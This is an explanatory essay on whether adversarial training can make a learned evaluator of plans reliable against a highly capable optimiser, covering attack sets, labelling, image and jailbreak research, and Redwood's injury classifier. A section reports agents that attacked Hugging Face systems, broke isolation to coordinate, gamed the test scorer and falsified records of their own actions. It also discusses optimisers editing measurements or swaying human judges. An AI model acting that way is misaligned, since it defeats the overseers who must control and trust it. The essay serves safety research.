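# Adversarial training against a superintelligent optimiser: the problems of defining the attack set and obtaining correct labels

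## What adversarial training needs, and why one would use it on an evaluator of plans

Adversarial training is a machine learning method for making a model reliable on inputs chosen to make it fail. A search looks for inputs that the current model gets wrong, a person or an automated process supplies the correct label for each, and the model trains on the labelled failures. The search then repeats on the updated model. Researchers developed the method largely on image classifiers, where failures are easy to produce and recognise.

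Writers on AI safety have considered a more ambitious use. Suppose that a learned function, the *evaluator*, scores plans for how good they are, and a very capable AI system, the *optimiser*, searches for the plan with the highest score. If the evaluator were right about every plan within the optimiser's reach, people could carry out the winning plan with some confidence. Adversarial training seems the obvious way to make the evaluator that reliable, but it needs two inputs that it cannot produce by itself, a statement of what the adversary may do and correct labels for whatever the search finds. Both are very easy to supply for images, but it is an open question whether anyone can supply either for the plans of an optimiser much cleverer than its makers.

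### A classifier, its loss and an adversarial example

An image classifier takes a picture as a long list of pixel values $x$ and returns a probability for each of several classes. Its output depends on many adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. In training, each picture comes with its correct label $y$, and a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how bad the classifier's answer is. A common loss function is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter rises, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

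An adversarial example is an input chosen so that the model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, it is so close to an ordinary picture that people see no difference. Zack Davis, in the post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (April 2024), explains why such inputs are easy to make. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, instead of the parameters, shows which way to move each pixel to increase the loss. Each pixel needs to move only slightly, because the effects add up over hundreds or thousands of pixels. If the loss has slope $g_i$ in pixel $i$, then shifting every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss raises it by roughly $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$.

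Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 6.4% when they altered each test image with one gradient step to increase the network's error, shifting each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The min-max formula

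Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data. Mądry and colleagues put an adversary inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\big], \qquad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

$W$ is the worst loss on a single picture $x$ with correct label $y$. The adversary may add to $x$ any perturbation $\delta$ from a set $\mathcal{S}$, the *attack set*, and picks the one that makes the loss $L$ largest. This is the inner search. $\mathbb{E}$ averages $W$ over pictures and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make this average as small as possible. In the experiments, $\mathcal{S}$ allowed each pixel to move up or down by at most $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. Such a set is called an $\ell_\infty$-ball.

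Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of any size, so one approximates it, and the usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), here run uphill. Each step has the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The search starts from a random point inside the permitted region around $x$. At the current image $x^t$ it computes $\nabla_x L$, the gradient with respect to the pixels, and keeps only the sign of each entry. It then moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel outside the permitted region to the region's edge. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a pixel that began at 0.50 may lie between 0.20 and 0.80. If a step of 0.01 moves it from 0.795 to 0.805, the projection returns it to 0.80. On MNIST the team took 40 such steps,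 enough to get from the middle of the region to its edge.

In the outer step, the perturbed image replaces the original in the training data, the label $y$ stays the same, and ordinary gradient descent updates the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, and Mądry and colleagues rely instead on experimental evidence that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

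On MNIST, the retrained network correctly classified 98.8% of the untouched digits, and 89.3% when the attack ran for 100 steps from 20 random starts. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 87.3% on untouched pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on untouched pictures. Network size also mattered. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every picture to the same class.

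If the worst-case loss is small for a picture, no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the network on it. This guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$, and on MNIST accuracy dropped sharply soon after $\varepsilon$ passed the value used in training. The guarantee also depends on the inner search having found the maximum, and PGD gives no proof that it has. The 2017 abstract described a guarantee against "any adversary". Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in the conference version under the same title, more accurately wrote "a well-defined class of adversaries".

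The algorithm does not compute two of the symbols in the formula, $\mathcal{S}$ and $y$. The designer has to specify $\mathcal{S}$, which Mądry and colleagues call the first step towards any guarantee. The label $y$ comes from whoever labelled the original picture, and the formula applies it to every perturbed copy. One labelled digit thus yields a new training example on every pass through the data, without further human labelling. This works only while $\mathcal{S}$ is small. Mądry and colleagues note that an adversary who may shift each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, for which the label "7" is no longer correct.

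### Evaluator, optimiser and labeller

When the inputs are plans rather than pictures, adversarial training involves an evaluator, an optimiser and a labeller. The evaluator is the learned function that gives a plan $p$ the score $E_\theta(p)$. The optimiser is whatever searches for plans with high scores. It may be a loop that draws a thousand plans from a language model and keeps the highest-scoring one, reinforcement learning that alters an AI system until its output scores well, or a superintelligent planner. The labeller is the person, group or procedure whose judgement counts as the correct value of a plan in training. One AI model may fill two of these roles, for example by both proposing and grading plans, but its errors in each role have different consequences.

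The evaluator is needed because the labeller is slow. A panel of experts might take a day to judge one plan, while an optimiser may need scores for millions. Reward models, the networks that AI companies train on human preferences and then use to train chatbots, are evaluators of this sort. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, argues that most proposals for aligning AI systems with human intentions depend, often without acknowledging it, on helper systems that train or check the main one. If so, the reliability of evaluators matters well beyond any single design.

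Suppose a health service wants shorter waiting lists and trains an evaluator on officials' ratings of past plans. In those plans, a shorter list nearly always meant that more patients had been treated. An optimiser then proposes writing once to every patient at the oldest address on file and removing those who do not reply. This would halve the list without treating anyone, and the evaluator gives the plan its highest score. The optimiser need not be malicious, since it was built only to find the highest-scoring plan, but the effect on the evaluator is the same as that of a deliberate attack.

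Adversarially training an evaluator differs from adversarially training an acting system. An acting system responds to situations with actions, and it fails when it does something bad in a particular situation. Such a failure does harm when that situation arises, either by accident or because a user brings it about. An evaluator assigns scores to plans, and the optimiser is drawn to any plan the evaluator overrates because it is searching for high scores. Worse, if developers also use the score to train an acting system, that system learns to produce the overrated plan habitually.

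Rewritten for this case, the formula becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\; \ell\big(E_\theta(p),\, V(p)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of plans that the optimiser may submit, $V(p)$ is the true value of the plan and $\ell$ is a penalty for the gap between score and value. The average over $\mathcal{D}$ has gone, since the optimiser does not start from some ordinary plan and nudge it. With it has gone the label that every perturbed picture inherited, and $V(p)$ has to come from somewhere else for each plan separately. For safety the formula is stricter than it has to be. A good plan with too low a score costs an opportunity. The dangerous event is a bad plan whose score beats that of every good plan in the search.

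### Why a small error rate is no comfort under search

Davis states the danger in a sentence of *Ironing Out the Squiggles*: a function that judges actions correctly almost always on natural inputs is still unsafe when it drives an enormous search for unnatural ones. The arithmetic is easy to do. Suppose that one plan in a million is bad and that the evaluator nevertheless scores it above every good plan. An optimiser draws $n$ plans independently and carries out the one with the top score. The chance that the draw contains at least one such plan, in which case a bad plan wins, is

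$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n \approx 1-e^{-n/10^6}$$

The table gives this chance, and for comparison the chance when the failure is a thousand times rarer.

| Independent draws | One such plan in a million | One such plan in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1% |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 63% |

On these assumptions, the risk depends on the product of the error rate and the size of the search. If retraining makes errors a thousand times rarer, a search a thousand times larger brings the risk back to its original level. Ordinary training does little to reduce the error rate in the first place, because a plan that turns up once in a million contributes only a millionth of its loss to the average that training minimises.

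The assumptions can make the calculation overstate or understate the risk. "One in a million" is the frequency of bad plans in the source from which the optimiser draws, and a different source has a different frequency. A million draws that are near-copies of one another count as fewer than a million independent draws. If some good plans score above the bad one, a larger search may find those first and the bad plan loses; the calculation assumes that none do. But a capable optimiser can guide its search. The MNIST network got 0.8% of ordinary digits wrong, and a single step guided by the gradient raised that to 93.6%. Guided search can reach in a few steps cases that independent sampling would need an astronomical number of draws to find, so the table is best read as describing a weak optimiser.

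Engineers distinguish average-case reliability (how often a model errs on inputs from some distribution) from worst-case reliability (how it performs on the worst input in a set). Good performance on one is weak evidence of good performance on the other. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million test points. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid, however, and along most of its axes the boundary lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so the network misclassified some points on the spheres. These errors existed even though the set of possible inputs was known exactly and a point's distance from the centre determined its correct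 label.

Testing an evaluator on random samples can only bound its error rate, however carefully it is done. After ten million independent trials without an error, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about three in ten million. At that rate, a search through a hundred million plans would still encounter about thirty failures. Adversarial training is useful because it searches for failures, as the optimiser will, rather than relying on random samples to reveal them.

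### The argument that both inputs are missing

Davis took the results on images as a clue that training may eventually remove such errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI alignment researchers, had disagreed on this question in 2018. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objects that it is unclear how adversarial training would apply to evaluators at all. The method needs a model of the attacks the adversary may use. Here the adversary is a superintelligence trying to optimise the universe, and it seems one would have to model it as able to do anything. The method also needs ground-truth labels, meaning the correct answers rather than a rater's opinion of them, and nobody has these for arbitrary situations.

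The claim about attacks is too strong if taken literally. If the evaluator reads plans of at most 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, then $\mathcal{P}$ is precisely defined and finite, with about $10^{470}$ members. That is too many to search exhaustively or to label more than a tiny fraction of. A plan may also set off events that its words do not describe, so a complete list of permitted texts would not cover everything the optimiser can bring about. A more defensible claim is that nobody has an attack set large enough to cover what a superintelligent optimiser may do but small enough to work with.

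According to the comment, the rule image researchers use to assign labels, that everything within a certain distance of a labelled example shares its label, will not carry over to plans. That seems right, at least for distance between texts, which is a poor guide to difference in value. Changing one account number in a plan to pay a hospital's suppliers can turn it into theft, while two plans with hardly a word in common may be equally good.

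The next option in the comment is to ask people to label whatever plans the search produces. This would be slow and expensive unless the learning system needed few examples, and machine learning needed many in 2024, when the comment appeared. To illustrate with invented figures, a million labels at one hour per plan would take one person about 500 years of full-time work. According to the comment, human judgement may also have adversarial examples. The possible remedy it gives is a better understanding of how philosophical questions get answered at all, which lies outside adversarial training.

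The problems of defining the attack set and obtaining correct labels are connected. In the formula for images, the designer kept $\mathcal{S}$ small enough that every perturbed picture kept its label. Matching a powerful optimiser requires a larger set, and each enlargement adds plans further from any that a person has judged. The designer therefore has to trade automatic labels against a realistic adversary, and the practical question is whether an intermediate set gives enough of both.

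The comment is a few paragraphs long and reports no experiment, so its argument still needs to be tested. It gives reasons to doubt that the worst-case guarantee carries over to evaluators of plans, but it does not rule out that training on the failures people can find and label would improve an evaluator. Some failures are easy to label once found; for example, any official who reads the waiting-list plan will see what is wrong with it. The argument would be much weaker if most of what a strong optimiser finds were of that kind, or if designers could restrict the optimiser to plans that people know how to judge. Designers who could restrict it to a few hundred such plans would have both inputs that adversarial training needs, but they would hardly need an evaluator, since experts could read the plans themselves.

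## Defining what the adversary may do

Researchers have tried attack sets ranging from pictures almost identical to a known one to every picture that a person can recognise. Any guarantee covers only the attacks in the set, so how useful a successful defence is depends on which set was chosen, and real attackers seldom stay within the narrow ones.

### Balls around known inputs, and unions of balls

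The pixel limit that Mądry and colleagues used on handwritten digits belongs to a family of sets called norm balls. Around a known picture $x$, the ball contains every picture within a distance $\varepsilon$:

$$B_p(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the measure of distance. For $p=\infty$ the distance is the largest change to any one pixel, for $p=2$ the ordinary straight-line distance, for $p=1$ the total size of the changes, and for $p=0$ the number of pixels that change. Raising each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 under $\ell_\infty$, 2.8 under $\ell_2$ and 784 under $\ell_0$. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 under all four measures.

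None of these distances closely matches human perception. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most pictures, a large one in every norm. They also tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against pixel changes of up to 0.3. Their attack could change the background freely but not the pixels near the strokes of the digit. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line at a random angle across the picture and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

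An obvious repair is to defend against several sets at once. If $\mathcal{S}_1,\dots,\mathcal{S}_k$ are the sets, the worst loss over their union is the largest of the separate worst losses:

$$\max_{x'\in \mathcal{S}_1\cup\dots\cup\mathcal{S}_k} L(\theta,x',y)=\max_{i}\;\max_{x'\in \mathcal{S}_i} L(\theta,x',y)$$

The trainer runs a separate search for each attack set and trains on the worst picture that any search finds, because a defence against one set does not automatically protect against another. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) notes that a defence against small changes to every pixel does not protect against small rotations.

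A union of balls still cannot include the background attack. Gilmer and colleagues found the altered digits so far from the originals, in every norm, that a ball large enough to contain them would also contain pictures of other digits. The designer can add "any change to the background" as a separate set, and later add lines, stickers and colour-inverted pictures, but can only add attacks that somebody has already thought of.

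### Perceptual distances and attacks withheld from training

A perceptual distance $d$ replaces pixel differences with a measure fitted to people's judgements of how similar two pictures look. The attack set becomes every picture $x'$ with $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$, and a one-pixel shift can count as a small change. However, whether people notice a change depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look for one, as Gilmer and colleagues observe, so no single $\varepsilon$ separates visible changes from invisible ones. If a trained network computes $d$, the measure also has errors of its own, and an attacker can search for pictures that look like $x$ to people but that $d$ places outside the set.

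A more basic objection is that few attackers need to make their changes inconspicuous. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automated copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example.

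Another approach is to withhold some kinds of attack from training and test the model on them. For example, a model trained on pixel changes and rotations can be tested for accuracy on blurred images. A good result is evidence that the training generalises to attacks it did not include, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the tester usually picks the withheld attacks from a list of known ones, without regard to the finished model. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, and that a defender who can sample from that distribution can train on it. If the attacker adapts to each new version of the model, the defender has no fixed distribution to train on.

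Dunn, Pouget and colleagues built such an attacker in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019). They took a generator, a network that draws requested digits from scratch, and trained it further until its drawings looked real and fooled a particular classifier. The classifiers they targeted had proofs that, for a known share of the test pictures, no attack within a given $\ell_\infty$ ball could succeed. The proofs were sound, but the generator worked outside those balls. Crowd workers who were shown the drawings that had fooled one of these classifiers saw the intended digit about 80% of the time.

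The team then tried adversarial training against the generator. In each round they retuned it against the current classifier, added 80,000 of its drawings to the training data and continued training until the classifier was almost perfect on them. In the early rounds the retuned generator pushed its success rate back above 80%, and much the same was still happening after thirty rounds. Dunn and colleagues suspect that an unrestricted generator is unlikely to run out of new failures. They are extrapolating from thirty rounds on small digits, but the result shows why accuracy on past attacks is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform against an adversary that can adapt to it.

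### Matching the set to a real attacker

Gilmer and colleagues advise designers to derive the attack set from what an attacker wants and can do. They describe five "action spaces", from narrow to wide. The last column of the table extends these spaces to plans.

| What the attacker may submit | Case in security | Counterpart for plans |
|---|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can detect | No compelling case | A given plan, reworded so subtly that no reader notices |
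| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated broadcast, visibly cropped | The same plan in a different description |
| Any input that looks genuine | A disguise that security guards do not notice | Any plan that reads like an ordinary proposal |
| Any input that carries a required content or payload | Spam or malware | Any plan that achieves a particular hidden aim |
| Any input at all | Using a fake face to unlock a stolen phone | Any plan at all |

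An optimiser that seeks only a high score falls in the bottom row because it need not preserve anything. An optimiser with a secret purpose has somewhat less freedom because its plan must also serve that purpose. If people read the winning plan before anyone carries it out, the plan must also look genuine. Each of these conditions shrinks the attack set, but none shrinks it to a neighbourhood of known plans.

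Researchers can easily pick the wrong attack set, even for a familiar machine. Much research on small perturbations was motivated by an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that this attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works in any light. Signs already get knocked over by accident, so a car has to cope safely with missing signs however robust its sign classifier is.

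Defending against the wrong attack set can also make a model more vulnerable. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, an attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed were more vulnerable to this attack than an undefended model, because training against perturbations had raised the error rate on ordinary pictures. An optimiser that draws thousands of plans and keeps the highest scorer works in much the same way. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought that how easily an attacker can find and repeat errors usually matters more than how much of the input space the model gets wrong. Both views apply to plans, because optimisers range from weak ones that find errors by chance to strong ones that find them directly.

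Designers also have to ask how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a hardened image model was better than an undefended one only if attacks of the specified kind made up at least 7.1% of its use. That threshold hardly matters for an evaluator used in a search for high scores, because the optimiser is always present.

### The unrestricted adversarial examples contest

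Brown and colleagues proposed a public contest with no distance limit. Defenders would submit models for a deliberately easy task, telling whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. Attackers would receive the defender's source code, training code and finished model, and would try to make the model fail with any picture they liked. They could alter a photograph, stage one or draw something new.

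With no original picture to inherit a label from, the contest needed another way to settle what each submission really showed. The organisers gave that job to a panel of human judges. An attack would count only if every judge agreed that the picture obviously showed a bird, or that it obviously showed a bicycle, and the model confidently gave the other answer. In symbols, the attack set is

$$\mathcal{U}=\{x : \text{every judge gives } x \text{ the same class, bird or bicycle}\}$$

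The attack set excludes anything ambiguous, so an attacker could not win with a picture that reasonable people disagree about. This set is far larger than any union of small balls, and a procedure rather than a formula defines it. Every attack requires human work, so the organisers planned to limit each team to ten submissions a day.

Models could also abstain, because Brown and colleagues wanted a model that never makes a confident mistake, which is a weaker demand than always being right. An attacker with complete freedom can produce very odd pictures of bicycles, and a model does no harm by declining to classify them. A model could therefore abstain on every attack and still win. To rule out models that abstain on everything, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private collection of ordinary pictures.

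The contest was to have no end date. Judges would check each week's attacks, the organisers would publish them, and defenders could appeal against a verdict. A single valid attack would break a defence, and a new defence would have to withstand all previously submitted attacks. Half the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days after the organisers opened it to attack, and the other half would go to the attackers.

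Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited entries to a contest. Before opening the full contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, $\ell_2$ perturbations and spatial changes to the picture. The leaderboard in the contest's repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, is a small experiment in defending against several attack sets at once. It lists each model's accuracy on bird-or-bicycle pictures, and each model could abstain on a fifth of them.

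| Model | Ordinary pictures | Spatial | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, trained on ImageNet (2018) | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Zhang and Li (January 2019) | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Defending against a known union of attacks is evidently possible on an easy task. But Brown and colleagues had predicted that many defences would over-fit to the fixed attacks and fail against others, and only the open contest could have shown whether these defences did so.

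The open contest seems never to have begun. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying the entry by Qin and Uesato and preparing a full launch. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an automated listing of the repository, still carried that notice in July 2024. By then the repository belonged to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a similar listing from December 2025, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020. The contest therefore produced a good definition of an unrestricted attack but did not show whether any model could withstand one, even when the task was only to tell birds from bicycles.

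The contest's two main devices, abstention and unanimous judgement, would be useful for evaluating plans, within limits. An evaluator can abstain by refusing to score an unfamiliar plan, though it may miss an opportunity by doing so. Unanimous judgement transfers less well. Pictures on which the judges disagreed were harmless because they were dropped from the contest, whereas a plan on which experts disagree remains available to the optimiser and may do great damage if the evaluator rates it highly. The evaluator would have to recognise every such plan and abstain from scoring it.

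### What changed with language models

For image classifiers, the ball was at least a reasonable way to define the attack set, because each error concerns a particular picture. An attack must keep that picture's content fixed, since turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog changes the correct answer too. Staying close to the original was a rough way to ensure this. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models removed this starting point. A chatbot should never produce dangerous instructions, whatever the prompt. A jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's safeguards, therefore has no original to stay near, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it.

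Defining the attack set by its results does not work either. If every prompt that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, so does asking the model to repeat a harmful passage the attacker has just typed in. The repetition reveals nothing new, but Rando and colleagues find no general standard for excluding such cases.

They also point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies of jailbreaks searched the output for set phrases. Later ones used a second language model to judge it, and many of those judges counted any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it was useless. An attack may also fool the judge that is supposed to detect it. A defence that filters its output with the same judge would automatically get a perfect score. Human judges don't fully solve the problem, since non-experts have trouble telling whether instructions for a bomb would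 work.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They divide an attacker's capability into computation, knowledge of the model and constraints on the input. They say an attacker with no constraints can typically get past any defence, so that case is more useful as a check on the test than as a realistic threat. They advise studying smaller problems that researchers can measure. This is sensible for research, but someone who has to approve an optimiser's plan can choose the smaller problem only if the optimiser is actually confined to it.

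Plans present the same two difficulties as jailbreaks, and their harm is also harder to judge because it lies in events that have not yet happened. When a jailbreak produces a dangerous recipe, an expert can at least inspect the text.

### What a planner can influence

Plans of at most 100 words, from a vocabulary of 50,000, already number about $10^{470}$. For texts of exactly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a vocabulary of the same size, the figure is

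$$50{,}000^{1000}\approx 10^{4699}$$

A machine that had scored a billion billion plans a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$ of them. Adversarial training can still help when there are too many possible inputs to check. There are about $10^{1888}$ possible MNIST pictures with 256 shades of grey, yet adversarial training on MNIST had some success because its designers confined the attacks to small balls around labelled digits. Nobody has found comparable regions for plans.

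A capable optimiser might influence more than the text. An evaluator often relies on measurements as well, so its score can be written as $E_\theta(p, m)$, where $p$ is the plan and $m$ the measurements. People judge some of the plans, and their judgements $h(p)$ become the training labels. An optimiser can gain by changing $p$, $m$ or $h$.

Changing $p$ is the case closest to research on adversarial images. A planner for a health service might learn that the evaluator gives extra credit to proposals that mention a pilot study, and so mention one in every plan. The attack set is a set of texts, which the designer can write down.

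Measurements come from instruments, databases and software. If the evaluator reads the length of the waiting list from a hospital database, an optimiser with access to that database can improve its score by editing the entries, even if the wording of its plan is innocent. A set of texts does not describe this possibility, so the designer needs a list of everything the optimiser can reach, directly or through people and machines that carry out its plans. Similarly, in the stop sign example, the attacker's best move was to change what the camera saw rather than the classifier.

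The people who judge plans can also be influenced. Gilmer and colleagues note that camouflage and disguises deceive human observers. Experiments have also shown that small perturbations can fool people who have little time to look. A plan might win approval through a persuasive summary or an offer of something the judges want. The attack set would then have to include whatever arguments and inducements can reach them. This is a particular problem for adversarial training because a mistaken judgement enters the training data as if it were the correct label.

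### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents have already acted outside the setting their testers assumed. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of their skill at breaking into software, when many of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave three outside investigators access to records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack.

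Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of an oversight, and they cooperated to find a general way to make the automated scorer pass them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an effort to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's earlier account, repeated in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, was that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which they wrongly expected the scorer to read. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale.

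The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, had to rely on often unreliable AI systems for much of the reading, and note that their data was missing a small part of the activity. The broad picture does not depend on the exact counts. According to The Decoder, a METR report from May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done.

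A designer who wrote down the attack set for this test in advance would probably have described a single agent with a single task in a sealed environment, and every part of that description turned out to be false. But the agents were far from omnipotent. They misunderstood how the scorer worked and spent much of their effort on a check that OpenAI had not put in place. The assumption that failed was about the agents' surroundings, and somebody could have tested it.

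### Whether limits give a usable set

The adversary's possible outputs, its knowledge of the evaluator and its computing power are separate, and saying that "it may do anything" conflates them. Intelligence does not remove limits on any of the three. A limit is usable only if it holds in practice and leaves a set of attacks small enough to search and label.

Limits on output are the most promising, because trainers can measure how strong they are by counting the possible outputs. Suppose that the optimiser may communicate only by ticking ten boxes on a form. However intelligent it is, it can fill in the form in only 1,024 ways, and trainers could examine them all. With twenty boxes there are about a million ways. At that point a learned evaluator starts to become useful, and trainers might hope to judge many combinations by judging the individual boxes in them.

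But the count has to include every channel. If the optimiser can also choose the minute within an hour at which the form arrives, and someone or something reacts to the timing, 1,024 options become 61,440. In the Hugging Face case, the testers overlooked a channel between agents, and the relevant set grew from what one agent could do to what hundreds could do together. A small channel can also have large consequences, since one box on the form might authorise a dam. The method works best where people wrote the options, understand them and can say what each combination would lead to, which excludes the open-ended planning that people would want a superintelligence for.

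Keeping the evaluator secret gives much less protection. The line-drawing attack on MNIST needed six tries and no knowledge of the network, and an optimiser learns something from every score it receives. If scores come in 100 levels, a thousand of them carry at most about 6,600 bits of information. That is far less than it would take to describe a large network, but an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Schwinn and colleagues endorse the rule in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. The case for the rule is stronger here, because a superintelligent optimiser could presumably infer a great deal about an evaluator from how people usually build them.

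A limit on computation, by contrast, leaves the set of possible plans unchanged but restricts which of them the optimiser can find. One could define the attack set as the plans that a given system would reach with a given budget. If the trainers can run the same system with a larger budget, they may find its failures first. But the plans a system can reach also depend on its search method, as the single gradient step on MNIST showed. If the trainers work out the set with a weaker search, they will leave out plans that only a better one can reach. A budget per agent is also misleading if agents pool their work. Limiting how hard the optimiser searches may still be worthwhile in itself, even if it does not define an attack set.

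So superintelligence does not imply that the optimiser may do anything. For narrow decisions with an enforceable list of outputs, a designer can define a usable attack set and test whether the enforcement holds. For open-ended plans in free text, the same limits exclude many plans but still leave far more than anyone can search exhaustively or label. Adversarial training can then only use the plans that a search happens to find.

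## Searching the attack set for failures

An attack set only says where failures may lie. The inner search has to find them, and training corrects only what the search finds. Let $\hat p$ be the worst plan that the search finds during training and $p^*$ the worst plan in the whole set $\mathcal{P}$. Then

$$\ell\big(E_\theta(\hat p), V(\hat p)\big)\;\le\;\ell\big(E_\theta(p^*), V(p^*)\big)$$

Training lowers the left side. The right side may also fall if the corrections generalise, but the method does not guarantee this. A later optimiser with a better search may find $p^*$, or something much closer to it than $\hat p$ was.

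The later search is likely to be better because trainers must repeat their search and pay for labels after every update, whereas the optimiser can use all its computing power on one finished evaluator. If each kind of failure took twice as long to find as the one before, an optimiser with a thousand times the trainers' computing power would find about ten kinds that they missed, since $2^{10}$ is about a thousand. The trainers would find only one more kind each time they doubled their own computing power.

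Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considers a much easier case, in which later inputs come from the same source as the training inputs and each draw is independent. A system passes $m$ checks without a failure and then faces $n$ further inputs. Let $q$ be the chance that it behaves acceptably on any one of them. If every value of $q$ was equally plausible at the outset, the chance of at least one failure in use is

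$$1-\int_0^1 q^{\,n}\,(m+1)\,q^{\,m}\,dq=\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million checks, 10,000 uses carry a risk of about 1%, and a million uses carry a risk of about 50%. Keeping the risk low therefore requires many times more checks than uses. But people want an evaluator when they need far more scores than anyone can check. An optimiser also does not draw its plans from the training source.

### The injury classifier

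In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research tested how far a mostly human search for failures could go with no restrictions on the inputs. They chose a task where non-experts can recognise a failure. A language model generates a fourth sentence to follow three sentences of fan fiction, and a classifier estimates the probability that the new sentence injures a character. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the language model generates another. Any injury that the classifier lets through counts as a catastrophe. The classifier is in effect a small evaluator, and the language model is a weak optimiser because it keeps generating sentences until one passes.

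Ordinary training used 166,210 snippets labelled by contractors, each consisting of a prompt and the fourth sentence that followed it. The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote snippets by hand, and could submit one if they believed that someone got hurt in it but the classifier put the probability of injury below 5%. This gave 1,492 training snippets, and the labellers judged that only 46% of them described an injury. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten attacks, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.

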